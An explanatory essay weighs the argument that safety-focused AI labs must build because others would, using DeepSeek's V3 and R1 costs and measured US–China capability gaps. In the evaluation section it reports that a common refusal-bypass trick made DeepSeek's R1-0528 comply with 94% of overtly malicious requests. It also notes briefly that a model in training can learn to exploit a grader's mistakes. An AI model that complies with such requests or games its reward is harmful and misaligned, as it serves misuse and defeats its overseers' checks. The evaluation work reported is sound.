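# DeepSeek's 2025 releases and what would happen if an American AI lab stopped building

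## What does it mean to ask what would happen if an AI lab stopped building?

American AI companies often defend their work by saying that if they stopped building more powerful systems, someone else would build them anyway. In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones at a low reported cost, and many people concluded that this "someone else" was now China. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and modify them. R1 is also a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Developers teach this skill largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

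"Someone else will build it" is a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would happen if one thing were different, in this case if a lab stopped building. Nobody can run that experiment, but the claim still has a definite meaning. News from China is highly relevant to one version of it and barely relevant to another.

### Why a safety-focused lab needs the argument

A company that regards AI as ordinary software can justify building it without asking what would happen if it stopped, because people want to buy its products. A safety-focused lab, meaning a developer of the most capable models that gives making AI safer as its reason for building them, has a harder case to make because it warns of a catastrophe while working on the technology that might cause it. To defend its work, it has to compare the current situation with a replacement baseline, which is the course AI development would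 take without that lab. The lab may well reduce the danger by building if development would otherwise be about as fast and less careful. But if development would be much slower without the lab, it is hastening the danger it set out to reduce.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known lab of this kind, and it explained its premise in the essay *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). The essay argues that rapid progress will probably continue, mainly because developers keep using more compute, the computing power that goes into developing, training and running AI models. It also argues that safety research needs models at the frontier, the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date. Anthropic added that safety work must not speed up the deployment of dangerous systems, and admitted that this was hard to reconcile with working at the frontier.

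Anthropic never wrote in the essay that others would build these systems if it did not, but its case for frontier research depends on that assumption. Anthropic's reasons were that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems of near-human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that renting access to another company's model is not enough for research on its inner workings. (Open-weight models have since weakened the last reason, because any researcher can examine their inner workings.) These are good reasons to have such a system in the laboratory if such systems are coming. If nobody else were going to build one, research on the dangers peculiar to it could wait.

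The missing condition appears in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out the values the company wants its models to have. It describes the decision to build as a "calculated bet" that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to less careful developers. The argument therefore depends on whether powerful AI is coming regardless, and on what would count as evidence for that.

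The 2023 essay gives one small example of this reasoning in practice. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began deploying it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic probably reasoned that releasing a model hardly better than those already public would do little to advance the frontier.

### How to measure the delay

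For any given capability, the effect of a lab on timing is a subtraction:

delay = date the capability arrives without the lab − date it arrives with the lab

A capability arrives when the first lab reaches it, so if one lab stops, the capability arrives when the first of the remaining labs reaches it. Suppose three labs are working towards a system that can carry out a months-long research project unaided. Labs A and B are American and Lab C is Chinese. They will get there on these invented dates: A in January 2030, B in April 2030 and C in January 2031.

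If A stops, the capability arrives in April 2030 instead of January, a delay of three months. If B stops, there is no delay, because A would still be first. If A and B both stop, C is first, and the delay is twelve months.

Now suppose C turns out to be much better than anyone thought and will arrive in July 2030. Or suppose C does not exist.

| Who stops | C arrives January 2031 | C arrives July 2030 | No Lab C |
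|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| B alone | none | none | none |
| A and B | 12 months | 6 months | no arrival at all |

The Chinese lab, C, would affect the first two rows only if it overtook B. Even if C halved its lag or vanished, A's departure would still cause a three-month delay, because B sets the date. In the bottom row, only C matters. Discovering that a Chinese lab is closer than people believed, as happened with DeepSeek, is therefore strong evidence about what would happen if all the leading American labs stopped, but very weak evidence about what would happen if only one did.

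### One lab, or all of them

People often confuse these two cases. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, telling the industry in September 2026, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". That is at least relevant as an argument about the whole country, but it does not follow as advice to a single company. If A pauses while B is still building, A gives the lead to B and gives China nothing.

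In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democratic countries stopped or slowed, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". "Nearly as fast" is a claim about the size of the delay, and one can check it by looking at how closely the American labs follow one another. "Keep going" doesn't specify how long the delay would be, so it would still be true if a Chinese lab kept going and arrived four years later.

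Amodei's own policy depends on a delay of that kind. He wants strict American export controls on the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. He says these could slow the autocracies by a few years and give the democracies a buffer to "spend" on building more carefully. In the toy case, if A and B both take nine months longer than planned, A arrives in October 2030, still three months ahead of C. If they take fifteen months longer, C, the Chinese lab, arrives first, in January 2031, and the world gains only twelve months. So C's lag limits both how much the American labs can delay the capability together and how long they can slow down without losing the lead.

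*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. By that standard, the twelve-month delay from a joint stop would be worthwhile, but the three-month delay from A's departure would matter little. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic can admit outside evaluators by itself, but it does not slow down alone. Limiting the pace of progress would require the other companies in democratic countries to take part, probably with government support, and any global measure would also require authoritarian governments.

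### When, who and how safely

A lab's absence can change when a capability arrives, who holds it first, and what safeguards come with it. If A stops, the first holder is another American company under the same laws, and if B stops too, it is a Chinese company. Amodei (2026) stressed the safeguards in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Whether a criminal can use a model for a cyberattack depends on the protections its developer built and tested, and whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it and how willing the developer is to hold it back.

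A lab can therefore have no effect on the date and still matter a great deal. Suppose that B, in the toy case, is the careful lab and A the careless one. B's departure delays nothing, but the world loses the safety research B would have published and the example it would have set. Anthropic made a similar argument when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models. It had previously promised to bring its own risks down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. Those others need not be Chinese. In the August 2026 text, Anthropic wrote that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, but also that the situation "has not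 yet arisen", so the argument is a forecast by a company with an interest in its conclusion.

There are also limits to what a careful lab can achieve by itself. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some safeguards the company had planned for later models, such as a robust defence against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible to put in place unilaterally.

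The defence of a safety-focused lab depends on other labs progressing just as fast without it, but with less care. Both can be true. However, the table above makes the condition on speed look easier to meet than it is, because it assumes that each lab's date stays the same when another lab leaves. If A's releases make B hurry, A's absence would delay the date by more than three months. Even B, which never comes first, may be bringing the date forward by pushing A to work faster.

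The independent researcher Andy Matuschak complained of this gap in *Anthropic*, his published notes on the 2023 essay. He found no discussion of how the company's actions would affect other labs, or of the enormous incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and staff would face. Amodei has since conceded part of the point. He maintains that Anthropic lowers the overall risk compared with a world without it, chiefly because other companies copy its good practices. But he also grants that this influence is strongest when Anthropic leads, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The lab is therefore most likely to do harm by speeding up AI development when it has the most influence over safeguards.

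### Two ways to say how far behind a follower is

Estimates of the delay in the all-labs case usually start from a statement such as "China is six months behind". *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two meanings of such a statement. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability.

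People normally quote the backward-looking gap because they can measure it from past releases. They take the follower's best model, find when the leader first matched it, and count the months. Even this measure is slightly imprecise, because models come out at intervals and seldom have identical scores. The forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends, as scaling01 notes, on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI helps with AI research.

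The two gaps are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did over the same range. If the follower trails by six points on some capability scale, and the leader gained those points in the last four months, the backward-looking gap is four months. But if the follower gains eight points a year, it needs nine months to make them up. Real estimates can differ by as much. For July 2026, scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months, but estimated that Chinese labs would need roughly 8.6 to 11 months from the April release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to match that model.

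Only the forward-looking gap is relevant to the counterfactual. Once the leaders have stopped, the delay depends on how long the follower takes to reach their level, which the leaders' past speed does not determine. Using the familiar backward-looking gap as the delay from a joint stop therefore underestimates the delay whenever the follower is slower than the leaders were.

Followers learn from leaders, which complicates even a good forecast of the forward-looking gap. One way they learn is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. They can also see from a frontier model which direction works, and scaling01 counts this among the likely reasons why catching up is easier than going first. Governments and companies can make this learning harder. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei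 wants measures against unauthorised distillation as well as limits on chips. But a forecast that extends the Chinese trend of recent years assumes there will still be a leader to learn from, and in the all-labs case there won't be.

Suppose that A and B, in the three-lab example, both stop in January 2029, a year before A would have reached the capability. C is a year behind, so it spends 2029 catching up with the last American models, which it can still study, and matches them in January 2030. With A and B still ahead of it, C would have needed another twelve months to reach the capability. Alone, it has to explore the dead ends itself and takes twenty months, getting there in September 2031. The delay is therefore twenty months instead of the twelve in the table. It could also be shorter than twelve months if C picked up the researchers, customers or chips that A and B no longer needed.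 If only A had stopped, C would have lost very little, because it could have kept learning from B.

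## What did DeepSeek release, and how little did it cost?

When DeepSeek released the models that made it famous, it belonged to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI in its trading. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021 and spun DeepSeek off in May 2023. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek alone because outside investors could not see a business model. By January 2025 DeepSeek had about 150 employees.

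DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model that answers without long reasoning, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, made by training V3 further, and an experimental forerunner called R1-Zero. It updated the models through 2025, with V3-0324 in March, R1-0528 in May, V3.1 in August (which combined quick answers and long reasoning in one model) and V3.2 towards the end of the year. The well-known cost figures are all for the original V3 and R1.

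In the week after R1 came out, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's claim a month earlier that training V3 had cost less than $6 million. That figure is probably accurate, but it covers much less than most people assumed.

### What made V3 cheap

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of their training is pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token of existing text, over and over, and each error nudges its parameters. The amount of arithmetic depends mainly on two things:

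training compute ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × number of training tokens

DeepSeek kept the number of active parameters small. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, as DeepSeek explains in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). This design is called a mixture of experts. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, most layers of V3 contain 256 small networks called experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. A router sends each token to the eight of the 256 experts that it scores highest for that token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have required 18 times as many.

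A mixture of experts is hard to train because the router tends to send too much work to a few experts, which leaves the others undertrained and the chips that hold them idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly relied on an adjustable bonus in each expert's routing score, lowering it after any step in which the expert had too much work and raising it when the expert had too little.

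The experts also sit on different chips, so tokens must travel between them. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. It kept much of the traffic from slowing the run by scheduling it alongside computation. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the chips did only about 23% of the arithmetic they were theoretically capable of. Epoch's analyst was puzzled that the run had cost so much.

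DeepSeek had three other important savings:

- **Compressed attention memory.** While a model writes, it looks back at earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and it keeps a record of them to avoid repeating work. In a long conversation this record fills the chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version, and Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93% compared with standard attention. This mainly makes the model cheaper to run.
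- **8-bit training.** V3 did much of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and which the chips multiply faster. The danger is that rounding errors build up. DeepSeek claimed to be the first to show that the method works on an extremely large model. But Patel and colleagues maintain that leading American labs had used it for some time, so DeepSeek may only have been the first to publish.
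- **Multi-token prediction.** V3 learned to predict further ahead than the next token, so it got more out of each passage. Users can discard the extra components afterwards, or keep them to make the model write faster.

V3 fits the known relationship between a model's size and the computing needed to train it. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, put V3's dimensions into standard formulas and got about 2.5 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour), compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

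Willison noted in *DeepSeek v3* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours to train on a similar amount of text, 11 times as many as V3. Llama also uses 11 times as many parameters on each token, all 405 billion of them compared with 37 billion for V3, which could account for roughly the whole difference in GPU hours. DeepSeek's achievement was to make a model this sparse that, in its own tests, still outperformed every other open model.

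### How R1 learned to reason

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how they taught V3 to reason without showing it any worked solutions. To make R1-Zero, they took V3 straight after pre-training and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The program compared the model's final answers to maths problems with the known answers, and ran the model's code for coding problems against a set of tests.

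At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The program rewarded an answer for being correct and for keeping its reasoning and its conclusion in the required places. The algorithm then compared each reward with the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 answers) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Leaving aside the reward for format, if 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can change in one step. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so the method needs a base model that already succeeds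 some of the time.

DeepSeek had introduced this algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, in earlier work. It is cheaper than the usual method because it does not require training a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. Guo and colleagues also chose not to use another AI model to grade answers to the reasoning problems, because a model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

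Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words associated with checking, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had told the model to check its work. The researchers acknowledge that V3's pre-training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

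R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning and was poor at ordinary writing. To make R1, the team went back to the pre-trained V3 and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. They then ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained the original pre-trained V3 on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correct answers.

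These stages hardly improved the model's mathematics, with R1 scoring 79.8% on AIME against R1-Zero's 77.9%. R1 did slightly worse than R1-Zero on a test of graduate-level science, but its score on a test of following precise instructions was much higher, at 83.3% against 46.6%. R1-Zero already had most of the reasoning ability, and the later stages made it a model that people would want to use.

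### The bill for the final runs

DeepSeek published the GPU hours for V3 when it released the model. It published those for R1 only in September 2025, in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. It calculated both costs using an assumed rental price of $2 per H800 hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
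| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
| **Both** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The V3 total is believable. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which would provide the reported pre-training GPU hours in 54 days, and Epoch AI found that these numbers fit the model's design. Outsiders can verify V3's size because anyone can download the model, but they have to rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text.

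The R1 total is easier to misread because it covers only the additional training that turned V3 into a reasoning model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that it comes on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. Headlines such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* leave out the earlier cost. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* compared the smaller figure with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training his company's foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million. Using the combined $5.87 million would be fairer. TechSpot also attributed the $294,000 to 80 hours on 512 chips, but at $2 per chip-hour that comes to only $82,000. Most of the money went on R1-Zero, which used the same number of chips for 198 hours.

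Even the combined cost omits most of what it took to develop the models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its total excludes earlier research and trial runs to test architectures, algorithms and data. Patel and colleagues write that it also excludes salaries, data collection and cleaning, and the cost of owning the hardware. They write that the compressed attention memory alone took a team several months to develop. DeepSeek also ran preliminary experiments for R1 on a smaller model using A100 chips, but the table lists no A100 hours.

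V3's post-training used outputs from an early R1-series model that DeepSeek had not yet released. The 5,000 hours listed in the table for post-training almost certainly also exclude the training of that model, because R1-Zero needed twenty times as many.

The rental price is hypothetical too. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* pointed out that DeepSeek did not rent its servers. The $5.576 million is best understood as the cost of renting the chips to repeat the V3 run once without mistakes, for someone who already had the finished recipe, the data and a competent team.

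### How much compute went into the reasoning

Before DeepSeek disclosed R1's GPU hours, Epoch AI had estimated that the step from V3 to R1 cost about $1 million. It estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 6 × 10²³ operations, a fifth as many as V3's pre-training. Epoch had to guess the settings from an older DeepSeek project. It assumed 1,024 questions per step with 64 answers each, but the real run used 32 questions with 16 answers each.

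Epoch's estimate was too high if DeepSeek's later figures are right. An H800 running for 101,000 hours would perform about 5.5 × 10²³ operations at the top speed Epoch assumed, and little more than 10²³ at the 23% efficiency of the V3 run. Reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU hours as V3, so R1 was even cheaper to add than Epoch thought.

There is no such figure for o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 roughly matched. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* lists the compute for o1's reasoning training as unknown and uses the old R1 estimate as a rough baseline. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether R1 was cheaper to train than o1. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output and OpenAI charged $60 for o1's, but Epoch thought most of this difference came from OpenAI's large profit margins.

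R1 also came out when good reasoning models were cheap to make. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written days after the release, Amodei argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. He said any company with a strong pre-trained model could therefore make a good reasoning model, but he expected that to end as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI did scale up quickly. According to Epoch AI, its o3 model came out four months after o1 and used ten times as much training compute, almost certainly for the reasoning stage.

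### What the whole company cost

Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which it shared with High-Flyer. These included roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, as well as H20s, another version made for China. The cluster that trained V3 would be about 4% of those 50,000 chips. They estimate that the servers for the full stock cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate.

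Amodei used the same count of 50,000 chips, valued them at about $1 billion, and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from what American labs spend. He said he couldn't be certain the report was true. His essay doesn't independently confirm the SemiAnalysis estimate, because he cites SemiAnalysis for the mix of chips.

The higher numbers also call for caution. High-Flyer used the same chips for trading, and DeepSeek used them to serve customers, so only part of the $1.6 billion should count toward V3's cost. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of the original paper because the number would reveal a larger chip stock. DeepSeek later reported using 512 chips for less than two weeks. That doesn't refute the estimate of 50,000 chips, but the omission is no longer evidence for it.

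Even if SemiAnalysis's estimate is three times too high, DeepSeek still had several hundred million dollars' worth of hardware. Patel and colleagues were confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history, and $500 million is about 90 times the cost of the V3 run.

### Was the low cost on trend?

Amodei also argued that V3's cost would be unsurprising even if one compared only the final training runs. He noted that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls steadily as methods and hardware improve. In 2020, his team had measured an improvement of 1.68 times a year from algorithms alone, and he guessed that the total was now about four times a year.

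He then compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had cost "a few $10M's" to train, nine to twelve months earlier. The calculation has two parts:

- After nine to twelve months at four times a year, a model as good as Sonnet should cost three to four times less.
- V3 was worse than Sonnet, by an amount that Amodei put at a factor of two in training cost, so a model of V3's quality should be another two times cheaper.

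Four times two is eight, so V3 would have been on trend if it had cost an eighth as much as the American models of a year before. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

He did not give Sonnet's exact cost. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the trend predicts $3.75 million for V3, so DeepSeek's $5.576 million was rather expensive. If Sonnet cost $45 million, V3 was almost exactly on trend.

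The result depends on the dates, however. Amodei counted the months up to January 2025, but DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, and elsewhere in the essay he puts the gap between the models at seven to ten months. Over that period the trend gives a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, which the additional factor of two raises to between 4.5 and 6.3. If Sonnet cost $30 million, it cost 5.4 times as much as V3, which is in the middle of that range. So V3 is still on trend, but Amodei's "at best" is no longer justified, because V3 may be ahead of the trend.

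The factor of two is the weakest part of the calculation. Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an improved version under the same name that October. *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, objected that Amodei called the October version much better at coding but gave the age of the original.

Amodei did not specify a version, and the article offers no proof. But the objection matters because his argument relies on an older version of Sonnet for the saving from the trend and a better version for the factor of two. If V3 was as good as the original Sonnet, the factor of two disappears and the trend predicts a saving of only 2.2 to 3.2 times. The saving compared with a $30 million Sonnet would then be about twice what the trend predicts. That would be a real achievement, but far less than the hundredfold advantage that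 people inferred from comparing $6 million with the budgets of entire American companies.

DeepSeek's own tests don't show clearly how much worse V3 was than the October Sonnet. V3 scored 42.0% to Sonnet's 50.8% on repairing real software, but 39.2% to Sonnet's 16.0% on competition mathematics. Amodei himself called the scaling comparison a crude average. He also had an interest in the answer, because he ran a competitor that had no reasoning model at the time.

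### The cost of a run and the cost of a lab

If a lab stopped building, its replacement would have to pay for working out what to train, as well as for one successful training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that 9.6% of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 went on the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. For two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

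If DeepSeek's final runs took up a similar share of its research compute, and those for V3 and R1 cost $5.87 million, the total would be roughly $26 million to $61 million. This is only a rough illustration, since DeepSeek trained other models in the same period and owned its chips. The lower end assumes that DeepSeek, like MiniMax, spent relatively little on exploration.

If followers save on exploration by learning from the leaders, final training runs should take up a larger share of their spending than of the leaders'. MiniMax's high share fits that prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to support a conclusion. If followers do save this way, DeepSeek's cost was low partly because American labs had already paid for the experiments that failed.

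The cost of a final training run indicates how many organisations could reproduce a known model, and DeepSeek's publications increased that number. Replacing a frontier lab would take an organisation that can find the next recipe, so the relevant cost is that of the whole organisation. This cost matters most if all the American labs stop, because a Chinese lab would then have to pay for its own exploration, and most Chinese labs have far less to spend than they do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* puts Anthropic's spending on compute in a single year at more than ten times that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

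## How far behind the American frontier have Chinese models been?

At first, the evidence that DeepSeek had caught up came from DeepSeek's own tests. The R1 paper of January 2025 compared V3 and R1 with two general-purpose American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. These are the percentages of questions or tasks each model got right:

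| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 74.6 | 78.3 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

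V3 beat GPT-4o on every test here except factual questions, but it beat Sonnet only at mathematics. R1 was level with o1 at mathematics and software repair, a little behind on science and far behind on facts. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from China. OpenAI had released the full o1 about six weeks before R1, so DeepSeek seemed only weeks behind on these tests, or four months behind counting from the o1 preview in September 2024.

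The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) offers a broader comparison by giving each model the single ability score that best predicts its results across benchmarks of differing difficulty. Epoch AI scores the December 2024 V3 at 133.1. In an earlier edition of the index, the June 2024 Sonnet scored 130.0 and the October one 134.1. The argument over whether V3 was cheap for its quality depended on which Sonnet it had matched. These scores put it between the two, though V3's margin of error includes the October version's score. R1 scored 139.3, and OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days later, scored 141.0.

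### What the US government found in 2025

R1 looked weaker when other people tested it, especially at work that takes many steps. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which summarises tests by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI compared R1, the May update R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it built with universities and other federal agencies. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran local copies of the weights, so the quality of DeepSeek's own servers did not affect the results.

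NIST later published many of the scores alongside those of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in November 2025:

| Test | R1 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
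| GPQA | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 66.7 | 91.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 89.8 |

The models were almost level on general knowledge. V3.1 came out two weeks after GPT-5 but scored about 30 points lower at hacking. R1's science score was about what DeepSeek had reported, but its score for repairing software was half of DeepSeek's figure. CAISI has since acknowledged that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in the prompts, the software around the model and the number of tokens it may use. That could explain part of the gap between R1's software repair score and DeepSeek's figure.

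The evaluation did not express the gap in months, and it was out of date almost immediately. Tom's Hardware (2025) noted that it left out V3.2, whose experimental version DeepSeek released the day before. CAISI could hardly have included it, but the omission mattered because Epoch AI scored the experimental version at 144.7, three points above the best DeepSeek model CAISI tested.

The widest differences were in safeguards. When the testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

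### From scores to months

Epoch AI measures the gap in time. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last day on which the best American model was no more than one ECI point ahead of it. From 2023 to late 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It was fourteen months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Every model at the frontier over those years was American.

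The average gap is much more reliable than the gap on any one day. When DeepSeek released the finished V3.2 on 1 December 2025, Epoch's scores put the best Chinese models at about 145, below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3 from April, so China was seven and a half months behind. In a later edition of the index, Epoch re-estimated the scores of the same models and gave V3.2 146.5 and o3 147.3, which is close enough to count as equal. By the same rule, that shift of less than two points cuts the gap on that December day to just under four months, because the next clear American advance was GPT-5 in August.

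Epoch AI's other well-known figure is an average lag of four months for open-weight models from January to May 2026. Epoch used a more lenient rule for this figure, so it does not show that China had almost halved its distance from the frontier. Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older American one in at least 5% of the reruns. Four months is therefore the age of the newest frontier model that the best open model had plausibly matched. The lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher central estimate.

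Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The first American model in Epoch's tables to pass that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind on the central estimates. But the margin of error on K2.6's score ran from 148 to 159, which overlaps with American models released as late as April 2026. Under the lenient rule, K2.6 gets credit for that uncertainty.

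The average gap in those five months was eight ECI points, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other. One can therefore correctly describe the same Chinese models as four, six or eight and a half months behind.

Epoch compared open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. This matters less because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Chinese companies made the strongest open models of early 2026. The distinction mattered more before then. An earlier Epoch study put the open-weight lag at three months between January 2023 and October 2025, while the Chinese lag averaged seven months over much the same period. The difference is probably partly because Meta, an American company, made many of the best open models in the early years.

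### Tests that outsiders cannot run

Of the main estimates, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) is the least favourable to China. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 and published results showing it was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. But CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI's method resembles Epoch's. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

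probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and compares the trend lines of the best American and Chinese models. Every 200 points on its scale triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, the best American model it tested, scored 1260, which gives GPT-5.5 about twelve times V4's odds of solving a typical task.

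V4 scored close to Opus 4.6 on most of the nine tests, and slightly higher on all three in mathematics. It was far behind on three others: 46% against 63% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles; 44% against 60% on PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in another programming language; and 32% against 46% on a set of hacking challenges. CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight, and the nine tests include only one in hacking and one in abstract reasoning. If those weights apply to these nine tests, the three where V4 was far behind make up half the result.

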